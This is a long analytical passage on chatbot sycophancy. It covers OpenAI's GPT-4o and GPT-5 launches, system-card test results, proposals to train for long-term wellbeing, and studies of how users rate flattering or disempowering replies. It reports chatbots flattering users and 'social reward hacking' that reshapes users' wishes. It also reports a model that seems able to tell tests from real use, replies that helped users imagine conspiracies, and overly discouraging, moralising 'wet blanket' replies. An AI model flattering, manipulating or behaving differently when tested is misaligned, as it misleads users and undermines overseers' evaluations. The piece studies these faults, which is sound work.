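In its first explanation, OpenAI had suggested a different remedy, giving heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That would replace a hasty judgement with a considered one, and it might help with a user who regrets sending the resignation letter. But the company would still be maximising user satisfaction. The blocking rule is for cases where the user is happy but the company has good reason to think something is wrong.

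### GPT-5 and the users who wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI's next major model, GPT-5, replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025 and was less sycophantic. *Egy korszak véget ér*, an article on the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus, reports that, by OpenAI's figures, the share of sycophantic replies in targeted tests fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6% with GPT-5. In OpenAI's early measurements of real use, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among subscribers. These large improvements came within months of the decision to start testing for sycophancy at launch.

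Many users found GPT-5 cold, and some felt that they had lost a friend. OpenAI had planned to withdraw GPT-4o at once, but within days Altman agreed to keep it for paying customers. "ok, we hear you all on 4o," he wrote (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, Fortune).

Users had reasons to protest beyond a taste for flattery. Subscribers told OpenAI that they used GPT-4o to develop creative ideas and needed time to move that work elsewhere. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Fortune that socially isolated or neurodivergent people could benefit from practising their social skills with a friendly chatbot, and that some users might grieve for it as they would for a friend. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports on a later study that found grief among some users of AI companions after a personality update.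 A company that changes a model to protect its users can therefore hurt some of them, and its launch tests may not cover that harm.

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) says that more than 170 mental health experts helped, and that the update cut replies that fell short of the desired behaviour by 65–80%. According to The Decoder, the share of replies that followed OpenAI's rules on emotional dependence rose from 50% to 97%.

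The same month, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange". He told employees that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to the memo that set the 5% target for daily users. Altman announced that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems and could relax some restrictions. Customers could choose a friendlier personality, and Gizmodo notes that the plans included erotica for verified adults.

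In December Altman declared a "code red" in response to competition from Google. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that he called for "better use of user signals". Eight months earlier, OpenAI had partly blamed its use of such signals for the faulty GPT-4o update.

None of this proves that OpenAI weakened a test. Under the view it adopted in May, a company can use signals more as long as its checks can still stop a launch. But the Code Orange message treats the safer model's failure to connect with users as a commercial problem. An employee who wants to block the next update because it seems a little too eager to please now has to argue against a company-wide target.

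OpenAI eventually overruled GPT-4o's admirers, announcing in late January that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February (OpenAI, 2026). It said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez puts this at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The New York Times had put ChatGPT's daily users in the hundreds of millions, so the true figure could be several times higher. The percentage also understates the model's appeal if it includes free users, who had no access to it after August. Some admirers tried to build their own copies using OpenAI's developer interface. When Altman appeared on a live podcast a week before the retirement, a host said that thousands of messages about GPT-4o were coming in.

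GPT-4o's retirement shows that OpenAI will refuse a request that some users care about intensely. It's a weak test of whether the company would accept a commercial loss, because most people had already moved to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI gave as a reason for the decision. OpenAI also said that feedback from GPT-4o's users had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let people adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. It wrote in its release notes that GPT-5.3 Instant, a later model, also "directly reflects user feedback" on tone and conversational flow. OpenAI was trying to keep the warmth people liked in GPT-4o without the sycophancy, and whether it succeeded depends on how good its tests are.

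### What developers test before launch

Developers publish many of their test results in system cards, documents that accompany a new model. In late 2025 OpenAI added mental health and emotional reliance to the safety tests it runs before every release. The emotional-reliance test checks whether the chatbot's replies break the company's rules on unhealthy dependence or attachment. In the first version of the test, a language model graded the replies.

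Later versions simulate a long conversation, with a simulated user whose messages change in response to the chatbot's. The conversations are deliberately difficult, so the scores don't show how often the chatbot breaks the rules in ordinary use. Each score is the share of the chatbot's messages that comply. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), from May, compares four of its Instant models, which are built to answer quickly:

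| Test | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 97.6% | 99.2% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| Mental health | 81.8% | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Self-harm | 84.2% | 97.6% | 92.4% | 91.3% |

On emotional reliance, the share of messages that broke the rules rose from 0.5% to 3.7% between the last two models. OpenAI says the change wasn't statistically significant, meaning that chance could plausibly explain it. But if the messages were independent of each other, a few hundred from each model would be enough to make a gap this large significant. So either the test was small or the failures were concentrated in a few conversations, and in both cases the test could miss a real deterioration.

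OpenAI also reviewed replies during an online trial, saw no increase in undesirable ones and released the model. It said it would investigate why the two kinds of evidence differed. This somewhat resembles April 2025, when a reassuring result from live users also outweighed a worrying one from before launch. But this time OpenAI says it checked the live trial for bad replies, and such a review can reveal faults that users enjoy.

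Small declines can add up, as they did in the self-harm scores. GPT-5.3 scored lower than GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.5 scored slightly lower again. OpenAI fairly describes GPT-5.5 as largely comparable to GPT-5.3, but it scored more than six points below GPT-5.2. A company that compares each model only with the previous one will miss the total decline.

The card's table of contents lists no section on sycophancy, the failure that led OpenAI to change its process. OpenAI may well test for it without publishing the result, but readers of the card can't tell whether GPT-5.5 Instant flatters people more than GPT-5.3 did.

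OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that this more recent model did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in simulated conversations on all three subjects. OpenAI trains the model not to engage in romantic role-play with users it believes are under 18, and not to present itself as a substitute for their real relationships. The model also shouldn't encourage users of any age to form an exclusive or dependent relationship with it. The card also reports improvements in all six categories of tests for under-18s, including emotional reliance.

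A month later, the advocacy group Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after its tests found failures in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). Both results can be true, because OpenAI was asking whether a model had improved on the last one, while Common Sense Media was asking whether the product was good enough for teenagers.

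Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that sycophancy was markedly lower than in Sonnet 4.6, but that "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising, were slightly more common. Anthropic is right to measure both, because a chatbot that told everyone their short story was terrible would get a perfect score on a test for flattery without being any more honest than one that praised every story.

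Anthropic's cards also report that two models from June 2026, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, did worse than earlier models on checks of how they respond to some discussions of suicide and self-harm. Anthropic says it largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, its own chat service. That is a sensible fix for people who use claude.ai, but it doesn't cover products that other companies build on the same models with their own system prompts. In September, Anthropic reported mixed results for Mythos 5.1 on a standard set of safety tests that includes user wellbeing.

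Tests on real conversations can reveal problems that an overall average hides. Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy in conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. The classifier assessed whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. In the results Willison quotes, 9% of all the conversations included sycophantic behaviour, compared with 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

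In Chatterji and colleagues' data, ChatGPT users seemed most satisfied with conversations involving self-expression, which includes talk about relationships. The two studies looked at different chatbots and sorted conversations differently, so the comparison is only suggestive. But it's uncomfortable that users may be especially satisfied with conversations on a subject where a chatbot is especially likely to flatter them.

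### Do the checks work?

One objection is that a check can detect only the problems somebody thought to look for. OpenAI warned in its May 2025 account that its tests won't catch everything. Before the April update, it had researchers working on emotional reliance and on chatbots that mirror their users, but it hadn't made that work part of the launch process.

Later tests have also missed some problems. Nina Vasan directs a Stanford laboratory that worked on a comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-4o in October 2025. She found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems but unable to pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. OpenAI's simulated conversations now test for some of these patterns, but they can't include the whole of a year-long relationship.

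Defenders of checks can reply that a company learns from every failure what to test next. OpenAI did not require HH to pass a sycophancy test before launch, but by August it was publishing sycophancy figures for GPT-5. Aircraft inspections are similarly useful even though inspectors learn some of what to look for from crashes. This is a good reply, but later tests do less for people who use the product before the company discovers the fault, and a fault that takes months to affect people will take at least that long to discover.

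Defenders can also point out that users exposed the problem, even though user approval had misled OpenAI. People in the A/B test liked HH on average, but ChatGPT's most vocal users hated it and complained within days. Written complaints, unlike clicks, give reasons, and OpenAI now takes advantage of this with some negative feedback. For both GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-6 Astra, it collected conversations in which users had flagged factual errors and tested whether the new model also made mistakes in them. This method won't work as well for flattery, because people seldom complain about praise they believe.

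A chatbot may also behave better during a test than with real users. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5's internal activity differed between tests and real use, enough that the model seemed largely able to tell them apart. So far the effect on its behaviour has been modest. OpenAI lists the same kind of awareness among the limits of its alignment tests for Astra. If the effect grows, a good score on simulated conversations about emotional reliance will be weaker evidence of how a model treats someone who really is lonely. Measurements of real conversations, like Anthropic's study of personal guidance, are the best protection against this.

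The tests also measure less than their names suggest. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi objects that OpenAI's measures of mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm check only whether the model violated a policy. A model can follow every rule and still give poor advice. It can also talk to a man every evening for a year, saying nothing wrong, while he gradually stops seeing his friends. Tests with simulated users can't detect that harm, because a simulated user has no friends.

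OpenAI applies these checks itself. It writes the rules, sets the limit, runs the tests and decides whether a decline is serious, and it also earns money from the launch. In November 2025 Georgetown Law (2025) proposed that companies reduce the risks of sycophancy through product safeguards, audits, independent evaluation and public disclosure. Outside audits would help most in a case like HH, where insiders had noticed something wrong but the company gave more weight to the usage figures. They would help less with a problem that neither the company nor the auditor had thought of.

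However, commercial pressure is a problem for other views too. A company that promised to maximise its users' wellbeing would face the same competitors, and its staff could choose a questionnaire likely to make the company look good or explain away a bad result. A blocking test at least gives staff a number and a limit, which they can only ignore openly. The commitment of May 2025 was therefore worth making, even though outsiders can't easily tell how often OpenAI has kept it.

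TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reports that some users think ChatGPT is still as sycophantic as ever, although the reporter's own five tests suggested otherwise. Five tests are too few to settle this, but anybody can repeat them, since sycophancy is mostly visible in the chatbot's replies. It is therefore better suited to a launch test than emotional dependence, where much of the evidence is in how people spend the rest of their day.

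## The view that long-term wellbeing or meaning should be the target

Some researchers think a chatbot that advises people about their lives should be trained on how those people fare afterwards, or on whether its replies serve what they care about, rather than on their approval. Testing for flattery doesn't require this change, because a company can still train its chatbot to win approval as long as the result passes the tests.

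The most practical proposal comes from Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026). In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, they ask providers to offer at least one opt-in mode trained and evaluated for users' long-term wellbeing. The ordinary chatbot would stay as it is for coding, summarising and other tasks where people can tell immediately whether a reply was good.

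### Why approval might be the wrong goal

Anderson and colleagues write that "what we want in the moment is not always what we need." A good parent doesn't give a child sweets on demand, and a good mentor doesn't tell a student that every idea is brilliant. People trust such advisers partly for their willingness to say unwelcome things. A chatbot gets little reward for doing so when developers train it on users' immediate ratings.

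Anderson and colleagues don't tie wellbeing to one philosophical theory, but they distinguish it from passing pleasure. Their examples include an athlete who suffers in the gym and is proud of it afterwards, and a smoker who enjoys cigarettes but despises the habit. A rating taken during the workout or the cigarette would be a wrong measure of either person's wellbeing.

Mark Zuckerberg's defence of whatever users choose relies on revealed preference, the idea that people's choices show what they value. Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) object in *Full-Stack Alignment* that a choice looks the same whether it comes from a considered value, social pressure or addiction. They add that more information is lost as it moves through a company. For example, a user wants a meaningful connection, but the software records engagement, managers see daily active users and investors see quarterly revenue,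 so nobody can tell whether the user found the connection.

Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, call for a broader change in *Positive Alignment*. They compare AI safety to twentieth-century psychology, which learned a great deal about mental illness without learning what makes a life go well. Similarly, a chatbot could pass every launch test and still do its users little good. They suggest that training a chatbot to support people's flourishing might prevent sycophancy and similar faults without a separate rule for each. They base this on an analogy with research in which positive psychology reduced psychiatric symptoms, so the idea remains unproven for chatbots.

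These arguments assume that users already have certain wishes and that the chatbot serves the right ones or the wrong ones. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, argue that a long relationship with a chatbot changes both what people want and how they judge whether they are getting it. For example, a woman who talks every night to a companion that never disagrees with her may start to find her friends difficult and rate the companion more highly by comparison. The company would then see satisfaction rise even though the chatbot hadn't improved.

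Kirk and colleagues describe "social reward hacking", in which a chatbot uses social and emotional cues to shape a user's wishes or judgement. This raises a short-term score, such as ratings or conversation length, at the expense of the user's long-term wellbeing, and it can happen without anyone intending it.

This problem affects later questionnaires as well as thumbs-ups. If the woman has come to expect less from friendship, she may truthfully report a year later that she regrets nothing. A follow-up would also need questions that depend less on her standards, such as how often she saw friends last month. It is unclear how much this matters in practice because, as Kirk and colleagues acknowledge, researchers have hardly studied it.

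### Over what period, for whom and in what role

According to Anderson and colleagues, developers who train on approval have made three choices, whether or not they discussed them. The developers measure success at the end of a single turn, count only the current user's satisfaction, and give the chatbot the role of a concierge, who does as the guest asks unless a rule forbids it.

The wellbeing mode would extend the period to days or weeks. Its developers would ask whether users had become clearer about a problem, regretted a decision or made progress towards a goal, and they would judge the course of a conversation instead of one reply. How far ahead to look is partly a moral question. Kirk and colleagues ask how a chatbot should weigh a person's present wishes against their future interests. They mention making its help slightly harder to get so that people keep up their own abilities,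 which a student might resent the night before a deadline but appreciate later.

Other people also have a stake in the advice. If a man asks for help writing a message that cuts off his sister, he can rate the reply, but she can't. Anderson and colleagues would add limits on harm to people outside the conversation and on damage to the facts that a society shares. They would also check whether the chatbot challenges some groups of users and flatters others. This part of the proposal fits awkwardly with the rest, because the man switched on the mode for his own good but would get a chatbot that also protects his sister's interests. Anderson and colleagues cite research linking concern for others with higher wellbeing, which may often reconcile the two aims, but not always.

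Anderson and colleagues would let users choose the chatbot's role. A concierge carries out the request, a collaborator thinks it through with the user, and a coach challenges the user when it matters. The coach would briefly explain its disagreement, based on the evidence or the user's stated goals, and the user could overrule it. Anderson and colleagues plausibly attribute the complaints about both GPT-4o's flattery and GPT-5's coldness to giving everyone the same role.

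The right role can also change partway through. Someone who began by cheerfully brainstorming about a business may have stopped sleeping by the fourth night. In this mode, the chatbot would look for signs of such a change, including growing certainty based on weak evidence, repeated requests for reassurance and reliance on it for everyday decisions. It could then slow down, point out the pattern and ask whether the user wants a different role. In more serious cases, it could then suggest outside help.

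### Turning later outcomes into a training signal

Reinforcement learning trains a chatbot by scoring what it does, and long-term outcomes are a poor source of scores. If a man talks to a chatbot on forty evenings and later says he wishes he had faced the facts sooner, that is one piece of feedback on several hundred replies, and it doesn't show which of them misled him. Computer scientists call this the credit-assignment problem.

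Anderson and colleagues illustrate the problem with a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. The chatbot replies that the other person is probably just busy. On any one evening, this reply may be kind and even true, and a rater would probably prefer it to a more probing one. Over several weeks, such replies can keep the user from looking honestly at the situation, even though each one would pass a test on its own. Anderson and colleagues describe three kinds of signal that could detect the problem, each requiring more resources than the last.

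The easiest measure to use is a score for behaviour that psychologists link to wellbeing. A reply to the anxious user would score well if it admitted that the signals could mean either thing, asked how the other person might see the situation, and offered sympathy without agreeing that all was well. A person or a language model can judge this from a single reply. But researchers would first have to check that such replies lead to better outcomes, and a chatbot trained heavily on the score might learn to raise it by ending every message with a question about how the other person feels.

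Laukkonen and colleagues also want early signs of long-term benefit, because long-term data are hard to collect at scale. They suggest measuring whether a conversation increased a person's sense of autonomy, competence and connection to others, which are basic needs in a well-known theory of motivation. They would also credit the chatbot for helping someone finish a task and learn to do it alone next time. A company that used this last measure might have to accept fewer return visits, since a user who has learned to write a difficult email no longer needs help with it.

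A more expensive option is a model that reads a conversation so far and predicts how things will turn out. Let V be the predicted chance that the user will say a month later that the conversation made the situation clearer. The developers can then reward each reply for the change it makes to the prediction:

reward = V(after the reply) − V(before the reply)

Suppose V is 0.40 when the anxious user asks for reassurance. The reply "probably just busy" scores −0.04 if it lowers V to 0.36, while a more honest reply scores +0.07 if it raises V to 0.47. The chatbot therefore gets feedback at every turn instead of waiting a month.

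Over a whole conversation, the rewards add up to the last value of V minus the first. If the developers replace the last value with what the user reported, 1 for clearer and 0 for not, the total depends only on that report and the starting point. The chatbot then can't raise its total by inflating the predictions along the way. This technique, called potential-based shaping, speeds up learning without changing which behaviour is best. But if the developers never collect the real reports, V is another reward model, and a chatbot can learn to exploit its mistakes. Anderson and colleagues also point out that the formula doesn't determine which outcome V should predict.

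The hardest signal to collect comes from comparing whole conversations once their outcomes are known. Developers would favour conversations that led to less regret or more clarity over those that ended in "I wish I'd seen it sooner." They wouldn't have to work out which reply was responsible, but somebody would have to follow up with the users. Two users with the same worry may also get different outcomes because the person they liked was interested in one case and not in the other, so developers would need many comparisons to average out the luck.

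Asking people about regret can miss some harms. A woman who leaves a decent partner on a chatbot's advice, for example, may never find out what she lost, and so may never regret it. Anderson and colleagues would also use established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale and the PERMA Profiler, which covers several dimensions of flourishing, including relationships and meaning. They would use follow-ups first for evaluation, and for training only after researchers had validated them. In training, they would keep helpfulness, emotional support, truthfulness and users' control over their own decisions as separate targets. They would also set firm limits on faults such as unjustified agreement, similar to a test that a chatbot must pass before launch.

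### Asking people what they pay attention to

A developer could also ask people what matters to them before training begins. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman propose a way to do this in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). They work at the Meaning Alignment Institute, a research group, and OpenAI supported the project.

They define a value as a set of things a person attends to when making a choice, where attending to them is part of living well and not just a means to an end. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend might check that it is open, which is only a means to an end, and that it is quiet enough for an intimate talk, which reflects a value. A value defined this way is more specific than a word such as "honesty", which may mean careful phrasing to one person and speaking from the heart to another.

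In their trial, 500 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and politics, each chose one of three questions and considered how a chatbot should answer it. The questions came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose son wouldn't do his homework, and someone asking which weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 had used. A chatbot built on GPT-4 interviewed the participants. If someone offered a slogan, it asked what they had focused on when making similar choices, or what a person they admired would notice. It then wrote up the answer as a short "values card" that the participant could edit. Some people who wanted to quote the Bible to the girl ended up with a card about helping her find trusted mentors with more experience of life.

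Next, GPT-4 wrote short stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants said whether the person in each story had become wiser. Their answers formed a "moral graph", a network of 85 values and 100 links, where each link points to the value that most people judged wiser in a given situation. Klingefjord and colleagues ranked the values with PageRank, the method Google developed for ranking web pages, which gives more weight to links from values that rank highly themselves. On the abortion question, the value described most often by women who had considered an abortion rose in this ranking as more people took part, but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes.

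About 89% of participants felt the process represented them well, and a similar share thought their own value had ended up in a fair position. That is impressive for a question about abortion. But GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so some of the agreement may be due to how persuasive the stories were. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that more research is needed on how much a convincing story sways people.

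To train a chatbot on the graph, developers would identify the situation at each point in a conversation, such as advising someone in distress, and look up the highest-ranked value for it. An annotator or a language model would then rate how well each possible reply follows that value. For the girl's question, the annotator would judge which reply does more to help her find someone wise to talk to, rather than which is nicer. Klingefjord and colleagues hadn't trained a model this way when they published the proposal, and they didn't know whether users would like the result.

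Making long-term wellbeing or meaning the target would change what annotators look for, but they would still be judging replies before anyone had acted on them. A chatbot might give a girl good advice about finding a mentor, for example, and she might never contact one. The ratings would measure whether the advice fitted people's values, and a developer would still have to follow up with users to learn whether it helped.

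The Meaning Alignment Institute also proposes paying suppliers by results. In its *Market Intermediaries*, an AI agent would represent a large group of consumers, interview them about what they want from a product, later check whether they got it, and pay the supplier according to the benefit. An AI assistant company would earn more if its users' lives went better, and gain nothing by keeping them online. Because the company couldn't control whether a user got divorced or lost a job, the contract would set a minimum and a maximum payment and spread the risk over many people.

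The institute planned to try this with 200 people in the summer of 2025 by arranging social events for them, which is very different from renegotiating the price of ChatGPT. Edelman and colleagues, whose paper includes the same idea, describe their general approach as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

### Paternalism, follow-up data and product design

Many people would resent a chatbot telling them what is good for them. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he wants to drink less, then months later asks it for a cocktail recipe. A chatbot acting as a concierge would give him the recipe, and a paternalistic one would refuse. The coach that Anderson and colleagues describe would remind him of his goal, then give him the recipe if he still wanted it. They argue that this isn't an imposition, because he chose the coach, the goal is his own and he can switch modes.

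Laukkonen and colleagues similarly distinguish guidance that people have authorised from goals that someone else sets for them. They would let individuals and communities adapt a chatbot to their own idea of a good life. They warn that training for a single measure such as happiness could distort people's lives, since a good life may include struggle. But they leave open what a chatbot should do when its assessment of someone's long-term interests contradicts what that person says.

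Letting users choose whether to turn on a coach answers most of the charge of paternalism, but those who turn it on are likely to be people who already suspect they need one. Someone who has fallen in love with an agreeable companion probably won't, and anyone who does can turn it off on a bad night. That seems the right rule for adults, but it means the mode may do least for the people its supporters worry about most. Choice also doesn't remove the company's influence. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that labels and default settings steer people, and they want outsiders to be able to audit both.

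Another difficulty is that a company that wants to know whether its advice worked has to ask people about their marriages, their drinking and their regrets, and it may be tempted to collect far more than it needs. The answers would also be incomplete, as with any follow-up questionnaire. Anderson and colleagues agree that this is hard. They would collect as little data as possible, from volunteers. They also point out that companies already train on engagement and retention, and that this training affects people's lives over time too, but nobody audits it.

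That reply answers the objection about noise better than the one about privacy. A company could randomly assign volunteers to two versions of the mode and compare their answers. With 10,000 answers from each group, it would have little trouble detecting a fall from 20% to 18% in the share who regretted taking the chatbot's advice, though it would still have to check that similar people had answered in both groups. So follow-ups could soon be useful for comparing versions, even if they remain too sparse for training the chatbot on individual replies. But the fact that companies already measure engagement does little to answer the privacy objection, because a record of when someone opened an app reveals much less than an account of why he left his wife.

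Some critics accept the goal but would not change the training. A company can add a coach button, write new instructions for the model or prompt users to take a break, all of which are quicker than changing a training objective. Anderson and colleagues reply that training a model for approval will keep counteracting such additions. They offer no experiment to show this, but the GPT-4o episode gives it some support, since a new system prompt wasn't enough to save the April update. A fair test would compare a coach that follows written instructions with one trained for the role, and ask both sets of users a month later how things had gone.

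Philosophers have long had reason to doubt that people can produce wellbeing by aiming at it. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, observed that people who pursue pleasure too directly tend to miss it. Elster's *States that are Essentially by-products* describes conditions that arise only from actions done for some other purpose, because trying to bring them about prevents them. Friendship is at least close to this. A man who joins a choir because he likes singing may make friends there, but he probably won't if he treats the other singers as possible cures for his loneliness. A chatbot might still help, since a third party can sometimes arrange what the people involved can't aim at, as a host does with a seating plan. But a system that developers reward whenever users report friendship or meaning may learn to produce only the feeling, perhaps by acting as the friend. It would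 be safer to train it to help users with activities they enjoy, such as singing, and to ask about friendship only occasionally and much later. John Stuart Mill thought that people stop being happy once they ask themselves whether they are. If he was even partly right, a wellbeing mode that sent a weekly questionnaire would itself do some harm.

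## Whether people rate highly what is good for them

Ratings are a good guide only if people can tell when a chatbot has helped them. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula can usually tell. But a woman who asks whether her husband is manipulating her may have no way to check the answer for months, and may leave him before she can.

### How users rate risky conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations in which Anthropic's chatbot Claude might undermine people's control over their own lives, and then checked how users rated such conversations. They call a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that the person's beliefs about it are false, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A transcript seldom reveals what somebody values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential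 for harm, which they divided into three kinds:

- Reality distortion potential means that a conversation could lead the user to believe something false. For example, Claude might confirm a user's fear of having a rare disease on the basis of a few common symptoms.
- Value judgement distortion potential means that the user hands moral judgements over to the chatbot, perhaps by asking whether he is a good person and accepting the verdict.
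- Action distortion potential means that the user hands over decisions or actions that ought to express his values. He might ask for a message to his ex-wife and send it word for word.

A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, graded conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe on each of these. The sample was about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. A smaller model first filtered out those with no bearing on the question, such as routine coding help. On a test set that people also graded by hand, over 95% of Opus 4.5's grades were within one level of theirs. This is a lenient test, since random guesses on a four-level scale would be within one level between half and three-quarters of the time.

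Severe potential was rare, at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for reality distortion, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software.

Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate set of 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Users gave 79.8% of them a thumbs-up. The rate was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential for reality distortion, and for those with potential for value judgement or action distortion. The researchers found the same pattern across subjects, so the explanation isn't just that users give higher ratings when they discuss some subjects, such as their marriages, than others, such as code.

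Some of the gap may be due to timing. The share of thumbs-ups rose from 76% in October 2024 to 84% a year later, and risky conversations became more common over the same period, especially after May 2025. The study compares risky conversations with the average for the whole period, so their ratings would be slightly above average even if users didn't care about the risk. If every risky conversation had come from June 2025 or later, when the average was about 83%, timing alone would put them three points above the average for the whole period.

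Ratings should also be treated with caution because few users leave them, each one covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. Someone who writes to Claude in a crisis at three in the morning may rate any answer highly out of gratitude.

Users give these conversations no fewer thumbs-ups than others. Sharma and colleagues seem right to conclude that users either can't see the risk in them or don't mind it. A company therefore can't detect this problem from its thumbs-up rate.

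### When users notice the harm

In some rated conversations, the user's own words suggested that harm had followed. Users who had come to believe something false, and in some cases had acted on it, still gave more thumbs-ups than average. But the share of thumbs-ups was well below average when users seemed to have taken on a value judgement that wasn't theirs or acted in a way that didn't fit their values.

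The people who had acted against their values had typically sent a partner, relative or ex a message that Claude wrote, and regretted it. Some complained that it hadn't sounded like them. The people with false beliefs were more likely to thank Claude for opening their eyes. Some ended relationships or sent angry messages because of a conspiracy that Claude had helped them imagine, and most expressed no regret.

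This suggests that users give lower ratings when they can see a harm. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the grading model often used the user's regret to identify harmful actions, and people who regret following a chatbot's advice are bound to rate it poorly. It also identified false beliefs partly by the user's enthusiasm for them. The comparison shows that people who have noticed a harm rate differently from people who haven't, but it doesn't show how often people notice harms.

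Users probably notice harm less often than the ratings imply. A man who sends a disastrous message may never reopen the chat to complain, and his thumbs-up from the night before will still count in Claude's favour. Sharma and colleagues looked for the same signs in the December sample and found evidence of harmful actions in 0.018% of conversations and of false beliefs taking hold in 0.048%. They found no evidence of harm to value judgements. They regard these figures as a lower bound, since people can act on bad advice without realising it or without telling the chatbot.

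A rating can reflect a harm only if the harm appears before the user gives the rating, and the user recognises it as a harm and blames the chatbot for it. A text message that the chatbot wrote for him and that infuriates his girlfriend within the hour may meet all three conditions. A false belief doesn't meet the second, because a user who recognised it as false would no longer hold it. Slow changes, such as losing touch with friends over a year, usually appear too late, and the user may put them down to a new job or to getting older.

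### What a preference model rewards

Chatbot makers don't usually train on raw thumbs-ups, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model (also called a reward model). It was about the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. With a language model's help, the researchers wrote 360 test conversations, each ending in a message that invited a disempowering reply. They had Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each conversation and used the preference model to pick the best from larger and larger groups of those replies.

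Disempowering replies became at most slightly more common, and no rarer, as the preference model was given more replies to choose from. This suggests that the model doesn't favor such replies the way users' ratings do, perhaps because its training covered honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness. But it also seems to offer little protection against them.

The individual examples raise the harder question of whether users are wrong to like these replies. In one, a user with a report due at five has eaten nothing by early afternoon, can't think straight, and asks the chatbot to decide what to do next. One reply tells the user to stop, eat whatever is within reach and then work for 45 minutes. The other gives much the same advice but adds that the user knows best and asks which option sounds more doable. The grading model classed the blunt reply as disempowering. The preference model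 gave it 0.84 and the gentler one −0.14. If the standard formula applies to these scores, people would prefer the blunt reply about 73% of the time.

A hungry, exhausted person who asks a chatbot to choose their lunch doesn't obviously benefit from being told to decide for themselves. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to others isn't bad in itself, that their grader was noisy, and that it sometimes graded replies with identical advice differently because one added a phrase such as "but you know best". They add that their results may reflect a lasting human wish to defer, not just a short-sighted one. So some of the popularity of "disempowering" conversations may come from better replies. That explanation is reasonable for choices like lunch, but not for a user who asks whether the neighbours are spying on him and is told that they are.

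### Advice about quarrels

An experiment can show how similar people rate different advice on the same kind of problem, which ratings from Claude's users can't. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, 2026) reports three experiments on conflicts between people, with 2,405 participants in total. The experiments compared the effects of a sycophantic AI model with those of a non-sycophantic one.

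They had first checked how common the problem was in 11 leading AI models. The models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving someone or breaking the law. The 49% is a relative figure, so if people approved of an action 40% of the time, the models would approve about 60% of the time.

In the experiments, a single interaction with the sycophantic model made participants less willing to take responsibility and repair the relationship. The 2025 preprint, also titled *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, reports that in two of the experiments, participants who had used the sycophantic model rated its replies as better, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again.

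This is stronger evidence than the Claude ratings because the experiments were randomised. As with OpenAI's GPT-4o update, people preferred the more sycophantic model and were keener to return to it. Those two results alone would not reveal that participants had become less willing to make up with other people.

An exploratory analysis in the preprint suggests a reason. The sycophantic model's replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view. A man who complains about his flatmate's washing-up may get a detailed, sympathetic account of his own frustration and nothing about the flatmate's night shifts. Everything in the reply may be true, and he can't mark it down for leaving out something he hasn't thought of.

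Apologising isn't always good. Some participants were presumably in the right, and someone whose partner mistreats them may be better off with less desire to patch things up. But a model that takes the user's side by default will also discourage people who ought to apologise. The more serious limitation is that Cheng and colleagues measured what people were willing to do, not what they later did. Someone who feels vindicated after talking to a chatbot may still apologise later.

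The effect also appeared in people who were neither gullible nor new to the technology, and the researchers conclude that anybody can be susceptible. This makes sense, since most people describing a quarrel hear only their own side.

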